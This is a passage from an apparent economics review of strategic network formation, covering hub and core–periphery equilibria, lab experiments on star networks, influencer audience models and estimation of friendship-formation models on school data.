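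This fits the surveys well, since the influencers in them resemble other people except in their interest in information. A 1% difference in costs is enough to give one person 99 contacts and everyone else one. But the same result rules out the networks with two or three hubs, which are the only ones that contain triangles.

### Clustering of 0.97 or 0.06

In the 2008 version, Galeotti and Goyal list high clustering among the features that core–periphery networks share with real social networks. Core–periphery networks do have high clustering by some clustering formulas, but not by others.

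Take three hubs and 97 followers. As in König's quasi-star, each follower has clustering of 1. A hub has 99 contacts, who form 4,851 pairs. Only 195 of these pairs are linked: the other two hubs with each other, and each of them with the 97 followers. A hub's clustering is therefore about 0.04, and

$$C_{\text{average}} = \frac{97 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.04}{100} \approx 0.97 .$$

For total clustering, there are 292 triangles, one among the hubs and 291 that join two hubs to a follower. There are 14,844 connected triples, nearly all of them centred on a hub, so

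$$C_{\text{total}} = \frac{3 \times 292}{14{,}844} \approx 0.06 .$$

This is no higher than chance, since the network has 294 of the 4,950 possible links, also about 6%. In a population as large as the Facebook sample, a network with three hubs would have average clustering of almost 1 and total clustering of about 0.0015.

With one hub, clustering is zero by both formulas. The triangles also depend on the assumption that information travels only one step. Followers link to all three hubs because no hub passes on what the other two have found.

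### Connectors who gather little themselves

Galeotti and Goyal also analyse the case in which people pass on everything they hear, without loss. The population still gathers 1 unit in total. Every equilibrium network is now a tree, so it has no triangles, for the same reason as in Bala and Goyal's model without decay. Each link must give the person who forms it at least 0.3 units that they couldn't get otherwise.

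A hub can now be a connector, who links other people without gathering any information. In one equilibrium, the connector pays for links to three people who gather 1/3 each, and everyone else links to the connector. In another, 99 people each gather 1/99 and pay for a link to the connector, who neither gathers nor pays. This connector has a utility of 2, compared with about 1.69 for the others.

However, hubs are no longer guaranteed. A chain of 100 people is also an equilibrium if one person gathers the whole unit and each of the others forms the link to the neighbour who is closer to that person. Small differences between people determine which network forms. If Ann has the lowest cost of gathering and is also the easiest person to link to, she becomes the hub and gathers everything. If Carol is the easiest to link to instead, she becomes a connector. She links to Ann, who gathers everything,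 and everyone else links to Carol.

The division of labour is less extreme if gathering and linking become harder the more a person does. In one example with six people, the hub of a star gathers 0.36 and each follower gathers 0.26. As the population grows, the amount each follower gathers falls towards zero.

Even a small loss of information can lead the hub to stop gathering. If each follower receives only 95% of what the hub gathers, each makes up the difference by gathering 0.05 units. The hub hears from all 99 followers, so it has far more than 1 unit and stops gathering, and the followers then have to gather more. When the population is large, the followers can do all the gathering in equilibrium. For example, if half of the information survives the two steps from one follower through the hub to another, each of the 99 followers gathers 0.02 units and the hub gathers nothing.

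Galeotti and Goyal therefore expect hubs to be pure connectors whenever information decays gradually. This is hard to reconcile with Katz and Lazarsfeld's finding that influencers typically got more information than others from radio, newspapers and television. The problem arises because followers inform the hub, so it would not occur on a platform where following someone sends no information back to them.

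### How well the model fits the surveys

The model reproduces the surveys' main finding, that a minority informs the rest, but it gets the size of the minority wrong. The surveys found shares of 20% and 25%, whereas the model limits the number of hubs regardless of the population's size. In a sample of 4,000 people, 20% is 800 influencers. For the model to produce 800 hubs, the cost of a link would have to be less than 1/800 of the cost of gathering all the information one person needs, and every follower would have to link to all 800.

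More plausibly, a large sample contains many small groups, each with its own influencer. One hub in a group of five is 20%. But such groups wouldn't stay separate in the model. If two groups each had a hub who gathered 1 unit, either hub could stop gathering, link to the other for 0.3 and save 0.7. To keep the groups separate, the modeller would have to assume that information is useful only locally, or that links between groups cost much more.

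The predicted degrees are also unrealistic. With 100 people and three hubs, each hub has 99 contacts, each follower has three, and nobody has a number in between. In real populations, influencers reach only some people, and their audiences vary in size. In *Networks in Economics*, a survey of the field, Goyal (2015) accepts that strategic models explain small and medium-sized networks well but not the complexities of very large ones.

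The hubs also depend on links being one-sided. If a link needed both people's consent and they shared its cost equally, a hub would pay 0.15 for each follower and learn nothing in return, so it would refuse them. Galeotti and Goyal show that everyone must then gather at least $k/2c$, which is 0.15 in the example. Since nobody who gathers has more than 1 unit in total, nobody can have more than five contacts. Networks in which everyone has three, four or five contacts are all equilibria. If followers can compensate hubs with money or favours, core–periphery networks are possible again, but so are networks in which everyone has the same number of contacts. The model therefore suits following and question-asking better than friendship.

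### Partial links

Kinateder and Merlino (2022), in *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation*, relax two assumptions behind the stark pattern of degrees. In their model, people choose the strength of each link, from 0 to 1, and the link's cost and the information it carries are proportional to its strength. People also differ in how much information they want. The table shows one of the model's strict equilibria for seven people, again with $c = 1$ and $k = 0.3$.

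| Person | Would gather alone | Gathers | Pays for links to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | Nobody |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | Person 1 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.8 | 0.10 each | Persons 1 and 2 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0 | Person 1, and person 2 at strength 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0 | Person 1 at strength 0.37 |

The two hubs no longer have equal audiences, because person 7 links only to person 1. The other five have one or two contacts, and three of them gather some information themselves. People who want more information never gather less than people who want less. If each link also had a fixed cost, someone like person 7 might prefer to have no contacts.

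The number of hubs is as limited as before. Kinateder and Merlino show that only the people who want the most information can be hubs, and that there can be at most three at these costs. If one person wants more information than everyone else, that person is the only hub and there are no triangles. If everyone wants the same amount, the strict equilibria are those of the original model.

When information flows only to the person who forms the link, the people who want the most information can be followers, so a large audience is not always a sign of greater interest in information. In an example with four people, two who would each gather 0.8 units alone become hubs and gather 0.4 each. The other two, who want 1 unit each, link to both hubs and gather the remaining 0.2 themselves.

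### Layers of influence

Herskovic and Ramos (2020), in *Acquiring Information through Peers*, explain hubs without any difference in how much people gather. Everyone receives one free piece of information about an unknown quantity $\theta$, and all these pieces are equally accurate. People can pay to see the information of others, in one direction only. They then choose an action, and lose the squared distance between it and the target

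$$(1-r)\,\theta + r \times (\text{average action of the others}).$$

An investor, for instance, may care about both what a company is worth and what other investors will do. The number $r$, between 0 and 1, is the weight people put on matching others.

Widely seen information is the most useful, because it also helps to predict how others will act. Anyone who watches one person therefore also watches everybody with a larger audience. Herskovic and Ramos show that people with large audiences have less reason to watch others. Together, these two properties produce a hierarchy in which each person watches everyone in the layers above. Audiences can therefore come in several sizes instead of two.

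But the network can have more than two layers only if additional links cost less than earlier ones. Suppose Dan, in the bottom layer, watches both Ann at the top and Bob in the middle, while Ann does not watch Bob. Dan already sees more than Ann, so Bob's information adds less for him than it would for her. If each further link costs at least as much as the last, a link to Bob would cost Ann no more than it costs Dan. So if Bob is worth watching for Dan, he is also worth watching for Ann, and the middle layer disappears. Herskovic and Ramos prove that the network is core–periphery when further links never cost less. Personal contacts take time, which is limited, so rising costs seem more likely than falling ones in most social settings.

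When people care almost only about matching each other, the limit on the number of hubs again doesn't depend on population size. Suppose the errors in people's information have the same variance as $\theta$ itself, and each link costs 0.05. In a network with three hubs, the link to the third is worth about 0.078 to a follower. With four hubs, the link to the fourth would be worth only 0.048, less than its cost, so there can be at most three. The empty network and networks with one or two hubs are also equilibria, because nobody gains much from watching someone no one else watches.

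## Tests of the hub prediction in laboratories and on online platforms

Bala and Goyal's model and the information-sharing model both predict hubs among people who are exactly alike. Surveys can't test this well, because researchers rarely know what people give up for each link or gain from it. In a laboratory, experimenters set the costs and benefits of links and pay subjects according to the network they form.

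### Stars among identical players

*It's all about connections* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2003) reports an early test of Bala and Goyal's model, with 160 students in Zurich in groups of four. The students all chose their links simultaneously, five times in a row, then moved to a second group and later a third. They earned 10 points for each person they could reach, counting themselves, and paid 5, 15 or 25 points for each link they started.

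The theory predicted behavior well when information flowed only to the person who started the link. Groups formed the predicted wheel in 41% of periods when links cost 5, 52% when they cost 15 and about 49% when they cost 25. With practice, the share of networks that were Nash equilibria rose from 13% in the first period to 83% in the last.

When information flowed both ways, the networks that the theory predicted never formed. At a link cost of 5, the only strict equilibrium is a star whose centre pays for all three links, and none of the 120 networks took this form. At a cost of 15, the only strict equilibrium is the empty network.

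Falk and Kosfeld's main explanation is fairness. The centre of the predicted star earns 25 points and everyone else earns 40. Subjects were more likely to change their links after a period with unequal earnings, even if those links had been a best response to the others' choices. Groups also abandoned equilibria they had already reached, so difficulty agreeing on a centre can't be the whole explanation. With two-way flow, they stayed in a Nash equilibrium for another period only 42% of the time at the lower cost and 11% at the higher one, compared with at least 82% with one-way flow.

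That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wheel is a strict equilibrium and none of the two-way equilibria that groups reached was. In each of those, someone could change their links without losing anything, so some of the instability may have been harmless experimenting.

Groups can also deal with unfairness by taking turns. *Superstars Need Social Benefits* (van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram, 2013) reports that Falk and Kosfeld later let some groups talk before playing, and that these groups reached equilibria and rotated positions. Siegfried Berninghaus and co-authors found rotation without talking, in an experiment where players could revise their links at any moment and the predicted network was a star in which the followers pay for the links.

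### One player who is worth more

*In search of stars* (Goeree, Riedl and Ule, 2005) tested whether differences between players make stars easier to form. Its 234 subjects, in Amsterdam and California, played in fixed groups of six for 30 rounds. Information flowed both ways along a link and lost value with distance, so a direct contact was worth 16 points, someone two steps away 12 and someone three steps away 9. A link cost 24 points. In a star whose followers pay for the links, the hub earns 5 × 16 = 80 points and each follower 16 + 4 × 12 − 24 = 40.

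This star is an equilibrium for six identical players, but none of the 210 networks that such groups formed was an equilibrium of any kind. In other groups, one player had a link cost of only 7, or was worth 32 points to a direct contact instead of 16. Either everyone knew who this special player was, or only that player did.

| Group | Stars in the last five rounds, special players known | Stars in the last five rounds, special players hidden |
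|---|---|---|
| Six identical players | 6% | – |
| One player with cheaper links | 17% | 27% |
| One more valuable player | 75% | 83% |
| One of each | 95% | 60% |

The valuable player was the hub in nearly all the stars that formed in the last two rows. Groups found that player even when they had to work out who it was from their earnings. But this took time, and stars were rare in the first five rounds of every version.

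The payoffs help to explain the difference. A link to an ordinary player without other contacts costs 24 and brings in 16, so nobody wants to be the first to link to a would-be hub. A link to the valuable player brings in 32, so it is profitable even for the first follower. A valuable hub also reduces inequality, because its followers earn 56 points while the hub still earns 80. Goeree and colleagues found that ordinary players were generally more likely to change their links when others earned more than they did, but this effect was not significant in groups where the valuable player was the only special one. With only four to seven groups in each version, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the contrast with identical players is very large.

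In these games, players could form links without the other player's consent. Carrillo and Gaduh, in *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, studied groups of six in which both players had to agree to a link. Play tended to settle on a pairwise stable network if one existed, and tended not to settle otherwise. When there were several stable networks, subjects tended to reach one with high payoffs. Laboratory groups can therefore find equilibrium networks, and their difficulty forming stars has more to do with the star's unequal positions than with finding an equilibrium.

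### Sharing the work of gathering

Subjects have more to decide in tests of the information-sharing model, because they choose how much information to gather as well as whom to link to. Goyal, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Acquisition and Exchange in Social Networks*, tested the model with 152 students in Utrecht, who played 24 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Players could revise their choices continuously for about two minutes, and only the choices in place at a random final moment counted.

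Access to $y$ units of information was worth $y(29-y)$ points, and each unit cost 5 points to gather. A player acting alone would gather 12 units. In equilibrium the group also gathers 12 in total, divided among up to four hubs when a link costs 10 points, up to two when it costs 24, and a single hub when it costs 36. The table counts a player as a hub if all three other players linked to them. In the last two rows, however, two incoming links are enough when a link costs 10 or 24 points.

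| | Link cost 10 | Link cost 24 | Link cost 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links per group | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Hubs per group | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Units each hub gathered | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Units the group gathered | 15.2 | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| Average earnings of hubs | 173.5 | 169.3 | 166.9 |
| Average earnings of others | 158.8 | 150.5 | 151.4 |

As predicted, cheaper links led to denser networks and higher earnings, and the typical player had access to exactly 12 units at every link cost. But exact equilibria were very rare, and only a quarter of the networks had a structure that the theory allows. Hubs gathered much less than the theory predicts for a single hub, and the other players gathered a good deal when they should have gathered nothing.

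Earnings contradict the theory most clearly. With a link cost of 36, the hub should earn 144 points and everyone else 168, but in the experiment hubs earned more than the others. Goyal and colleagues explain this by the order of moves. If the hub cuts back from 12 units to 11, each follower's best response is to gather the missing unit, because doing without the hub would cost far more. The hub also has access to the units its followers gather, which brings its total to 14. Its earnings rise to 14 × 15 − 55 = 155, and each follower's fall to 163.

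They calculate that a single hub can cut back to 7.2 units at the two higher link costs before followers would drop the link or connect to each other instead. The observed averages, 7.3 and 7.4, are very close to this. At the lowest link cost the calculation gives 10 units, but hubs gathered only 6, perhaps because several players often shared the role.

In half of the rounds, one randomly chosen player could gather at a cost of 3 instead of 5. The theory predicts that this player will be the only hub. In 203 cases, a player received links from all three others, and 116 of these (57%) involved the low-cost player, compared with 25% expected by chance. A small advantage therefore influences who becomes a hub, but it didn't reduce the number of hubs or links as the theory predicts.

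### Paying people for their followers

Influencers often enjoy having an audience, or earn money from it. *Competition for Status Creates Superstars* (van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram, 2014) added this benefit to the information-sharing model by giving players 0, 22 or 66 points for each follower. Subjects in Amsterdam played in fixed groups of four or eight for 75 periods, and information flowed only to the person who started a link.

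Each unit of information cost 55 points to gather, and each link cost 70. The first unit was worth 92 points, the second 60, the third 25 and the fourth 19, so someone alone would gather two. In the only type of equilibrium for a single period, one hub gathers two units and everyone else links to the hub. Without payments for followers, the hub earns 42 points and each follower earns 82. The payments make being the hub more attractive, but they don't change this equilibrium, because nobody can attract followers while the others' choices stay fixed.

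| Points per follower | Group size | Stars in the last 25 periods | Units hubs should gather | Units hubs gathered on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9% | – | 1.8 |
| 0 | 8 | 11% | – | 1.8 |
| 22 | 4 | 86% | 2 | 2.2 |
| 22 | 8 | 73% | 4 | 3.5 |
| 66 | 4 | 53% | 4 | 3.6 |
| 66 | 8 | 86% | 8 | 7.1 |

Without the payments, the theory's prediction failed again. Players earned an average of 33 points per period in groups of four and 39 in groups of eight, less than the 42 they could have earned by gathering two units and ignoring everyone else.

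The predictions in the fourth column come from a simple contest. Suppose the hub gathers $x$ units and a follower considers gathering $x+1$ to take over. Everyone except the old hub would switch to the challenger, who would receive payments for $n-2$ followers and save the cost of a link. With $b$ points per follower and $f(x)$ for the value of $x$ units, the challenge doesn't pay if

$$55(x+1) \;\ge\; (n-2)\,b + 70 + f(x+1) - f(x).$$

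With four players and 66 points per follower, a hub who gathers three units is narrowly vulnerable, because the left side, 220, is one less than the right side, 132 + 70 + 19 = 221. A hub who gathers four units is safe. With eight players, the hub has to gather eight units to be safe. The published version, *Competition for Status Creates Superstars* (2020), calls the general principle challenge-freeness.

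In the larger groups with the highest payment, up to five players at a time competed by gathering more than two units during the first 25 periods. Eventually all but one gave up, and the winner then gathered nearly twice the four units that would have been best for the group.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues say that competition makes the earnings of hubs and followers roughly equal. This holds with eight players and 22 points per follower: a hub who gathers four units earns 130 points and the followers earn 126. But with 66 points per follower, a hub who gathers eight units earns about 226 while the followers earn 134. The hub keeps this large advantage because a challenger would have to gather a ninth unit and would get only six followers instead of seven.

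People seem to have worked hard to be hubs rather than to repay their followers for linking to them. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested for gratitude by imposing the networks from earlier groups on new subjects, who received the same payments for followers but could choose only how much to gather. Very few of the hubs in these imposed networks gathered more than a selfish player would.

The separate 2013 experiment, in which information flowed both ways, also supports a role for audience payments. With a payment of 12 points per follower, 11 of 14 groups settled on a stable network, compared with 3 of 13 without it. In the groups of eight with payments, stars became much less common in the last ten of the 50 rounds, as one would expect if hubs work mainly to keep their position in future rounds.

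### Larger groups

Groups of eight are still much smaller than an online audience. *Connectors and Influencers* (Choi, Goyal and Moisan, 2022) examines whether hubs become influencers, who gather the information, or pure connectors. The hubs in Utrecht were in between. At the highest link cost, they gathered about 38% of their group's information, compared with an equal share of 25%.

Larger groups can also find it harder to coordinate. With one-way flow, groups of ten come close to forming the wheel and achieve over 90% of the possible payoff, while groups of fifty form sparse, disconnected networks and achieve less than half. These results don't show that large groups would also fail to form stars, because a missing link isolates only one follower in a star but can cut off many people in a wheel.

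### Audiences of every size

The laboratory games reward groups for settling on one hub or a few. On platforms such as Twitch, where people broadcast live video, audiences come in every size. In *A meritocratic network formation model for the rise of social media influencers*, Pagan, Mei, Li and Dörfler (2021) obtain this pattern from a very simple rule based on evidence from Twitter.

Every user produces content, and everybody agrees on how the users rank by quality. Users come across one another at random. They follow someone new only if that person's content is better than anything they already follow, and they never unfollow anyone. If Ann comes across the users ranked 40th, 12th, 30th, 3rd, 7th and 1st, in that order, she follows the 40th, 12th, 3rd and 1st. After that she follows nobody else, so the network stops changing once everyone has found the top user.

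The expected audience follows from one observation. Ann follows the user ranked $r$ only if she meets that user before any of the $r-1$ better ones. Each of these $r$ people is equally likely to be the first she meets, so the probability is $1/r$. This applies to the $N-r$ users who rank below $r$. Each of the $r-1$ users who rank above $r$ has one fewer competitor to consider, since they can't follow themselves, so for them the probability is $1/(r-1)$. For every rank below the top, the expected audience is therefore

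$$(N-r)\cdot\frac{1}{r} + (r-1)\cdot\frac{1}{r-1} = \frac{N}{r}.$$

In a network of $N$ users, the top user has $N-1$ followers. Among 1,000 users, the second-ranked has about 500, the tenth 100 and the hundredth 10. The number of followers is inversely proportional to rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. It corresponds to a power-law distribution of follower counts with an exponent of 2.

The model also produces triangles, because everyone follows the top user. If we ignore the direction of links, any other user with $d$ contacts has the top user among them, and the remaining $d-1$ contacts all follow the top user too. The clustering around each such user is therefore at least $2/d$. With 1,000 users, people follow about 7.5 others on average and have at most 15 contacts on average, so average clustering is at least about 0.13, roughly nine times the chance level. No two people are more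 than two steps apart. The model produces no homophily, because everyone looks for the same thing.

Pagan and co-authors compared the prediction with large data sets from Twitch and report that audiences there follow the predicted pattern. Many models predict that audiences fall with rank, but at different rates, so the slope of the curve helps distinguish between them. Under preferential attachment with an exponent of 3, the tenth-largest audience would be about 32% of the largest, compared with 10% under Zipf's law.

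Even a perfect match wouldn't establish that quality is the cause. In Jackson and Rogers' meeting model, in-degree approaches the same curve when newcomers find nearly all their contacts through other people, but a person's rank depends on how early they joined, not on their quality. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on audience size, or at least data on when each broadcaster started.

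*The Web Graph as an Equilibrium* (Kouroupas, Markakis and colleagues, 2015) gives a more strategic account of one-way links. The players are the owners of web pages, who choose which pages to link to and how likely visitors are to click on each link. An owner's payoff is the page's traffic multiplied by its quality. PageRank measures traffic as the share of time that someone clicking through the web at random would spend on the page. Quality depends partly on the page's links, so a link may be worthwhile even though it sends visitors elsewhere. Kouroupas and co-authors prove that a Nash equilibrium exists under certain conditions on how links affect quality. In this model the owner of a popular page also has to choose its links, whereas the top user in the Twitch model has nothing to decide.

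### When a platform decides whom people meet

Laboratory subjects could see everyone in their group, and in the basic Twitch model all users are equally easy to find. Real platforms recommend some people far more than others. The same reasoning shows how this changes audiences. If users meet the person ranked $s$ with a probability proportional to some weight $w_s$, they follow the person ranked $r$ with probability

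$$\frac{w_r}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_r}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 users. The middle column again covers random meetings, but stops after each user has had 100. The last column assumes that the platform shows users in proportion to the audiences they would have under Zipf's law, so $w_s = 1/s$.

| Quality rank | Random meetings, search complete | After 100 random meetings | Popular users recommended, search complete |
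|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 95 | 999 |
| 2 | 500 | 91 | 333 |
| 10 | 100 | 63 | 34 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Without recommendations, Zipf's law takes a long time to appear. A user needs about 1,000 random meetings on average to find the top-ranked user, and far more on a platform with millions of members. With recommendations, seven or eight meetings are enough. But recommendations also shrink the audiences of everyone below the top, and the hundredth-ranked user loses about 80% of theirs.

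Pagan and co-authors found that their results hold when popular users are easier to meet. In their model, an early favourite of mediocre quality can't block a better rival forever, provided the platform sometimes shows the rival to everyone. If the platform never shows the rival, nobody can follow them, however good they are. The result also depends on users agreeing about quality and continuing to search. A recommendation system can affect how long they search and what they come to like.

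Some laboratory findings probably apply online better than others. Identical players' failure to agree on a hub may matter little online, where people differ in quality and a platform can direct everyone to the same person. Competition for an audience seems more likely to matter. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite two studies of Wikipedia. One used the blocking of the site in mainland China as a natural experiment and found that contributions to the Chinese edition were higher when more people could use it. The other found that contributors did more after fellow editors gave them informal awards.

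The size of the effect can't carry over directly, though. With 1,000 players and 22 points per follower, a hub would have to gather about 400 units to be safe, a hundred times as much as with eight players. No one could work that much harder, and one person would still have the entire audience. The contest explains why people with large audiences put in so much effort, but not why there are so many audiences of different sizes. The search model explains the range of sizes, but it doesn't explain the effort.

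## Link-choice models estimated on real networks: do people value common friends?

Outside the laboratory, researchers see only people's links and have to use them to infer what people value. This is especially difficult for triangles. Two people with a common friend may become friends because the common friend makes the link more valuable. But triangles can also form when nobody cares about common friends, because similar people may link for reasons that the data don't record.

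Suppose a survey finds six students who form two separate triangles, and every friendship costs each friend 3. Two sets of preferences would make this network pairwise stable:

- **A taste for common friends.** A friendship is worth 2, plus 2 for each common friend. Friendships inside a triangle are worth 4 and a friendship between the triangles would be worth 2.
- **Hidden similarity.** Three of the students play in a band and the other three skateboard. A friendship is worth 4 if the two share a hobby and 2 if they don't, and common friends add nothing.

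If the survey doesn't ask about hobbies, we can't tell from this snapshot whether students value common friends or are friends because they share a hobby. The two explanations lead to different outcomes when a friendship is interrupted. Suppose Ann and Bob, who are in the same triangle as Carol, fall out for a month. If students value common friends, Carol's friendships with Ann and Bob are now worth only 2 each, so they end too. After the quarrel, all three stay friendless because any first friendship would be worth less than it costs. If the hobby is what matters, Carol keeps both friends, and Ann and Bob make up.

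In *Homophily and transitivity in dynamic network formation*, Dano, Graham and Sbai Sassi (2026) say that separating the two explanations for triangles matters in practice because temporary interventions can change a network permanently if people value common friends, but generally not if triangles come from lasting similarity between people.

### A school with 669 students

Christakis, Fowler and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Model for Strategic Network Formation*, estimated a model of link choice on one school from the Add Health survey. The school had 669 students and 1,541 friendships, an average of 4.6 friends each.

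In the model, the school starts without friendships, and every pair of students meets exactly once, in random order. They become friends if both gain from it. Students respond to the network as it stands when they meet and don't anticipate later changes. The log odds that student $i$ wants to befriend student $j$ are

$$\text{traits and classes} \;-\; 0.14\,d_j + 0.004\,d_j^2 \;+\; 2.66 \times [\text{common friend}] \;+\; 1.22 \times [\text{three steps apart}],$$

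where $d_j$ is the number of friends $j$ already has and each square bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise. The traits are sex, grade, age and participation in sport. Differences in any of them make a friendship less likely, and each class that the two take together adds 0.12.

In these estimates, a common friend makes two people far more likely to become friends. Take two 17-year-old boys in grade 10 who play no sport, have no classes together and have one friend each. If those friends are different people with no link between them, the probability that the two boys become friends is about 0.9%. If both have the same friend, it is 36%. One common friend has the same estimated effect as 22 shared classes.

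Christakis and colleagues don't know the order in which students met, and there are too many possible orders to try them all. Their algorithm starts with a guessed order, estimates the coefficients as if it were correct, then reshuffles 1% of the meetings and tends to keep new orders that make the observed network more likely. They compared the full model with a version that leaves out everything about the existing network. The clustering and distance figures below are calculated from their counts.

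| | Real network | Traits and classes only | With network terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 656 | 40 | 460 |
| Total clustering | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average number of friends | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.44 |
| Standard deviation of number of friends | 3.29 | 2.92 | 3.15 |
| Students with no friends | 70 | 40 | 51 |
| Mean distance between connected students | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Pairs with no path between them | 25% | 13% | 18% |

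Random friendships would produce about 16 triangles, so the recorded traits add very few. With the network terms, the model produces many more, but still only 70% of the real number. One possible reason for the shortfall is that each pair meets only once, so two students who meet before they have a common friend get no second chance to become friends once they have one. For the same reason, the final network need not be pairwise stable.

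The comparison shows that the recorded traits, which leave out race, neighbourhood and clubs, can't explain the triangles. It doesn't show that students value common friends, because the model has no other way to produce the remaining triangles. The model assumes that the random part of each student's liking for another is independent across pairs, which rules out hidden groups.

Hidden groups could account for the number of triangles. Suppose the students belong to 67 groups of about ten, and any two members of a group are friends with probability 0.43, regardless of who their other friends are. Each student then has about 3.9 friends inside the group, and the groups contain about 640 triangles. A researcher who fitted the model of Christakis and colleagues to this school would find a large coefficient on common friends, even though no student cared about having friends in common.

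The same doubt applies to the model's policy forecast. Christakis and colleagues predict that single-sex classes would reduce the rate of friendship between boys and girls by a third, from 0.55% of pairs to 0.37%. The forecast assumes that shared classes cause friendships. If students take the same classes because they already share interests or friends, separating them would have less effect.

### Why some choice processes lead to exponential random graphs

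Angelo Mele's models let pairs meet repeatedly and drop links as well as add them. Under certain conditions, the long-run result is an exponential random graph, in which network $g$ has the probability

$$P(g) = \frac{e^{Q(g)}}{\sum_{g'} e^{Q(g')}} .$$

The function $Q$ adds up a value for each link, triangle or other pattern in the network, and the sum in the denominator covers every possible network. *Approximate Variational Estimation for a Model of Network Formation* (2017) assumes that only one pair meets at a time, that every pair has some chance of meeting, and that this chance doesn't depend on whether the two are already linked.

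The remaining conditions concern payoffs. A single function $Q$ must capture everyone's incentives, so that adding the link $ij$ changes $Q$ by exactly what the link is worth to the people deciding on it. Call this change $\Delta$. When $i$ and $j$ meet, they also receive a random shock to the value of their link. With the usual assumption about the shock, they end up linked with probability $e^{\Delta}/(1+e^{\Delta})$. If each network occurs with a probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, the link forms as often as it breaks:

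$$e^{Q(g)} \cdot \frac{e^{\Delta}}{1+e^{\Delta}} \;=\; e^{Q(g+ij)} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}} .$$

The two sides are equal because $Q(g+ij) = Q(g) + \Delta$. This holds for every pair, so further meetings leave the probabilities unchanged. *Tractability and Phase Transitions in Endogenous Network Formation* (2023) shows that, in a similar process, the local peaks of the distribution are Nash equilibria of the game without shocks. The shocks therefore determine which equilibrium is likely, which theoretical models usually do not specify.

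Suppose that in a network of three people, each link multiplies the network's weight by 1/2, and a triangle multiplies it by a further 4. The empty network has a weight of 1, the three networks with one link have 1/2 each, the three with two links have 1/4 each, and the triangle has 1/8 × 4 = 1/2. The weights add up to 3.75, so the triangle has a probability of about 13%. Without the triangle bonus, it would be about 4%.

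For 669 students, the same sum would have $2^{223{,}446}$ terms, a number with more than 67,000 digits. Nobody can calculate that sum exactly, so researchers have to approximate it, for example by simulation. The number of possible networks also casts doubt on the theory, because the long-run probabilities describe a real network only if people have had time to move through a good part of those possible networks. *Tractability and Phase Transitions in Endogenous Network Formation* concedes that this is difficult to justify for large groups.

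Small changes in preferences can also transform the whole network. *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (2025) explains such jumps by feedback, since each completed triangle makes further triangles easier to complete. Suppose the log odds of a link are −3 plus $b$ times the share of the population who are friends with both people. In a very large population, about 5% of possible links exist in the long run when $b$ is 9.1, and more than 99% when it is 9.2. On both sides of the jump, two friends of the same person are linked hardly more often than any other pair. A uniform taste for common friends therefore fails to produce the sparse network with many triangles that it was meant to explain. This sensitivity is one reason for the unstable estimates that Chandrasekhar and Jackson warned about.

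In *A Structural Model of Homophily and Clustering in Social Networks*, Mele (2022) avoids this by dividing people into communities that the researcher can't observe. Payoffs differ between communities and depend on who a person's direct contacts and common neighbours are. The process settles into a hierarchical exponential random graph, in which strong dependence between links stays within communities, so feedback can't spread through the whole population. Using Add Health friendships, Mele reports that the model's equilibrium levels of homophily and clustering match those usually found in real social networks.

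Mele's model allows for both explanations of triangles, a taste for common neighbours and hidden similarity. But it infers the communities from the same links that form the triangles. A tightly knit set of friends could be a community whose members like each other, or people who became friends through one another. With only one snapshot of the network, how much of the clustering the model attributes to each explanation depends on its assumptions about how communities work. Martínez Dahbura, Komatsu and colleagues (2023), in *Homophily and Community Structure at Scale*, applied a model with hidden types to over 30,000 users of Eight, a Japanese app for managing business contacts, so the approach is at least practical for large networks.

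Coefficients in exponential random graph models can also be misleading measures of taste. In *Preference or opportunity?*, estimates from models of this type differed between schools even though students' tastes did not.

### Building networks from links and triangles

Chandrasekhar and Jackson's subgraph models avoid the sum that is impossible to compute. Each pair of people forms a link with one probability, and each set of three forms a triangle with another probability. These links and triangles form independently and can overlap. The models suit friendships that begin in a study group or a shared flat, where several links form at once.

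A researcher who counts triangles in the finished network will count some that nobody formed as a triangle. *Tractable and Consistent Random Graph Models* (2012), an earlier version of the work, calls these incidentally generated. If $p_T$ is the probability that three people form a triangle directly, and $q$ is the probability that two of them are linked in some other way, the probability of seeing a triangle is

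$$p_T + (1-p_T)\,q^3 .$$

In the school that Christakis and colleagues studied, 0.69% of all pairs are friends, so $q$ is at most 0.0069. At most 16 of the 656 triangles would then be incidental, and at least 640 would have formed directly.

This is a problem for the simplest version of the model. Triangles that form independently in a school of 669 students rarely share a link, so 640 of them would use about 1,900 links, but the school has only 1,541. Its triangles must therefore share many links. Four students who are all friends with one another, for example, form four triangles with only six links. Chandrasekhar and Jackson also allow larger groups as building blocks, but each type of group adds another probability to estimate.

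They report that their models match the main characteristics of networks much better than stochastic block models, in which links depend only on people's traits. But we can't tell why triangles form from how often they form. Three flatmates who become friends form a triangle whether they value common friends, resemble one another or share a kitchen.

### Features with and without their own parameter

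A good match means little if the model has a parameter for the feature being matched. *Exponential-family Random Network Models* (2012) illustrates this with another Add Health school. Its model has six terms for students' numbers of friends, three for the number of students in each grade and two for homophily by grade. Simulated schools match the counts included in the model because the estimation forces the averages to agree, and the paper calls this match "expected". The model also reproduces 16 statistics on friendships within and between grades quite well. This match is more informative because the model has only two homophily terms, so most of the 16 figures are predictions.

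The same distinction affects how to interpret the results of Christakis and colleagues. Their model has an intercept that fits the average number of friends, and a term for common friends that is included to produce triangles. It also has a term for differences in sex, which helps it match the rate of friendship between boys and girls (0.55% in the model and 0.56% in the school). These matches are therefore little evidence that the model is right.

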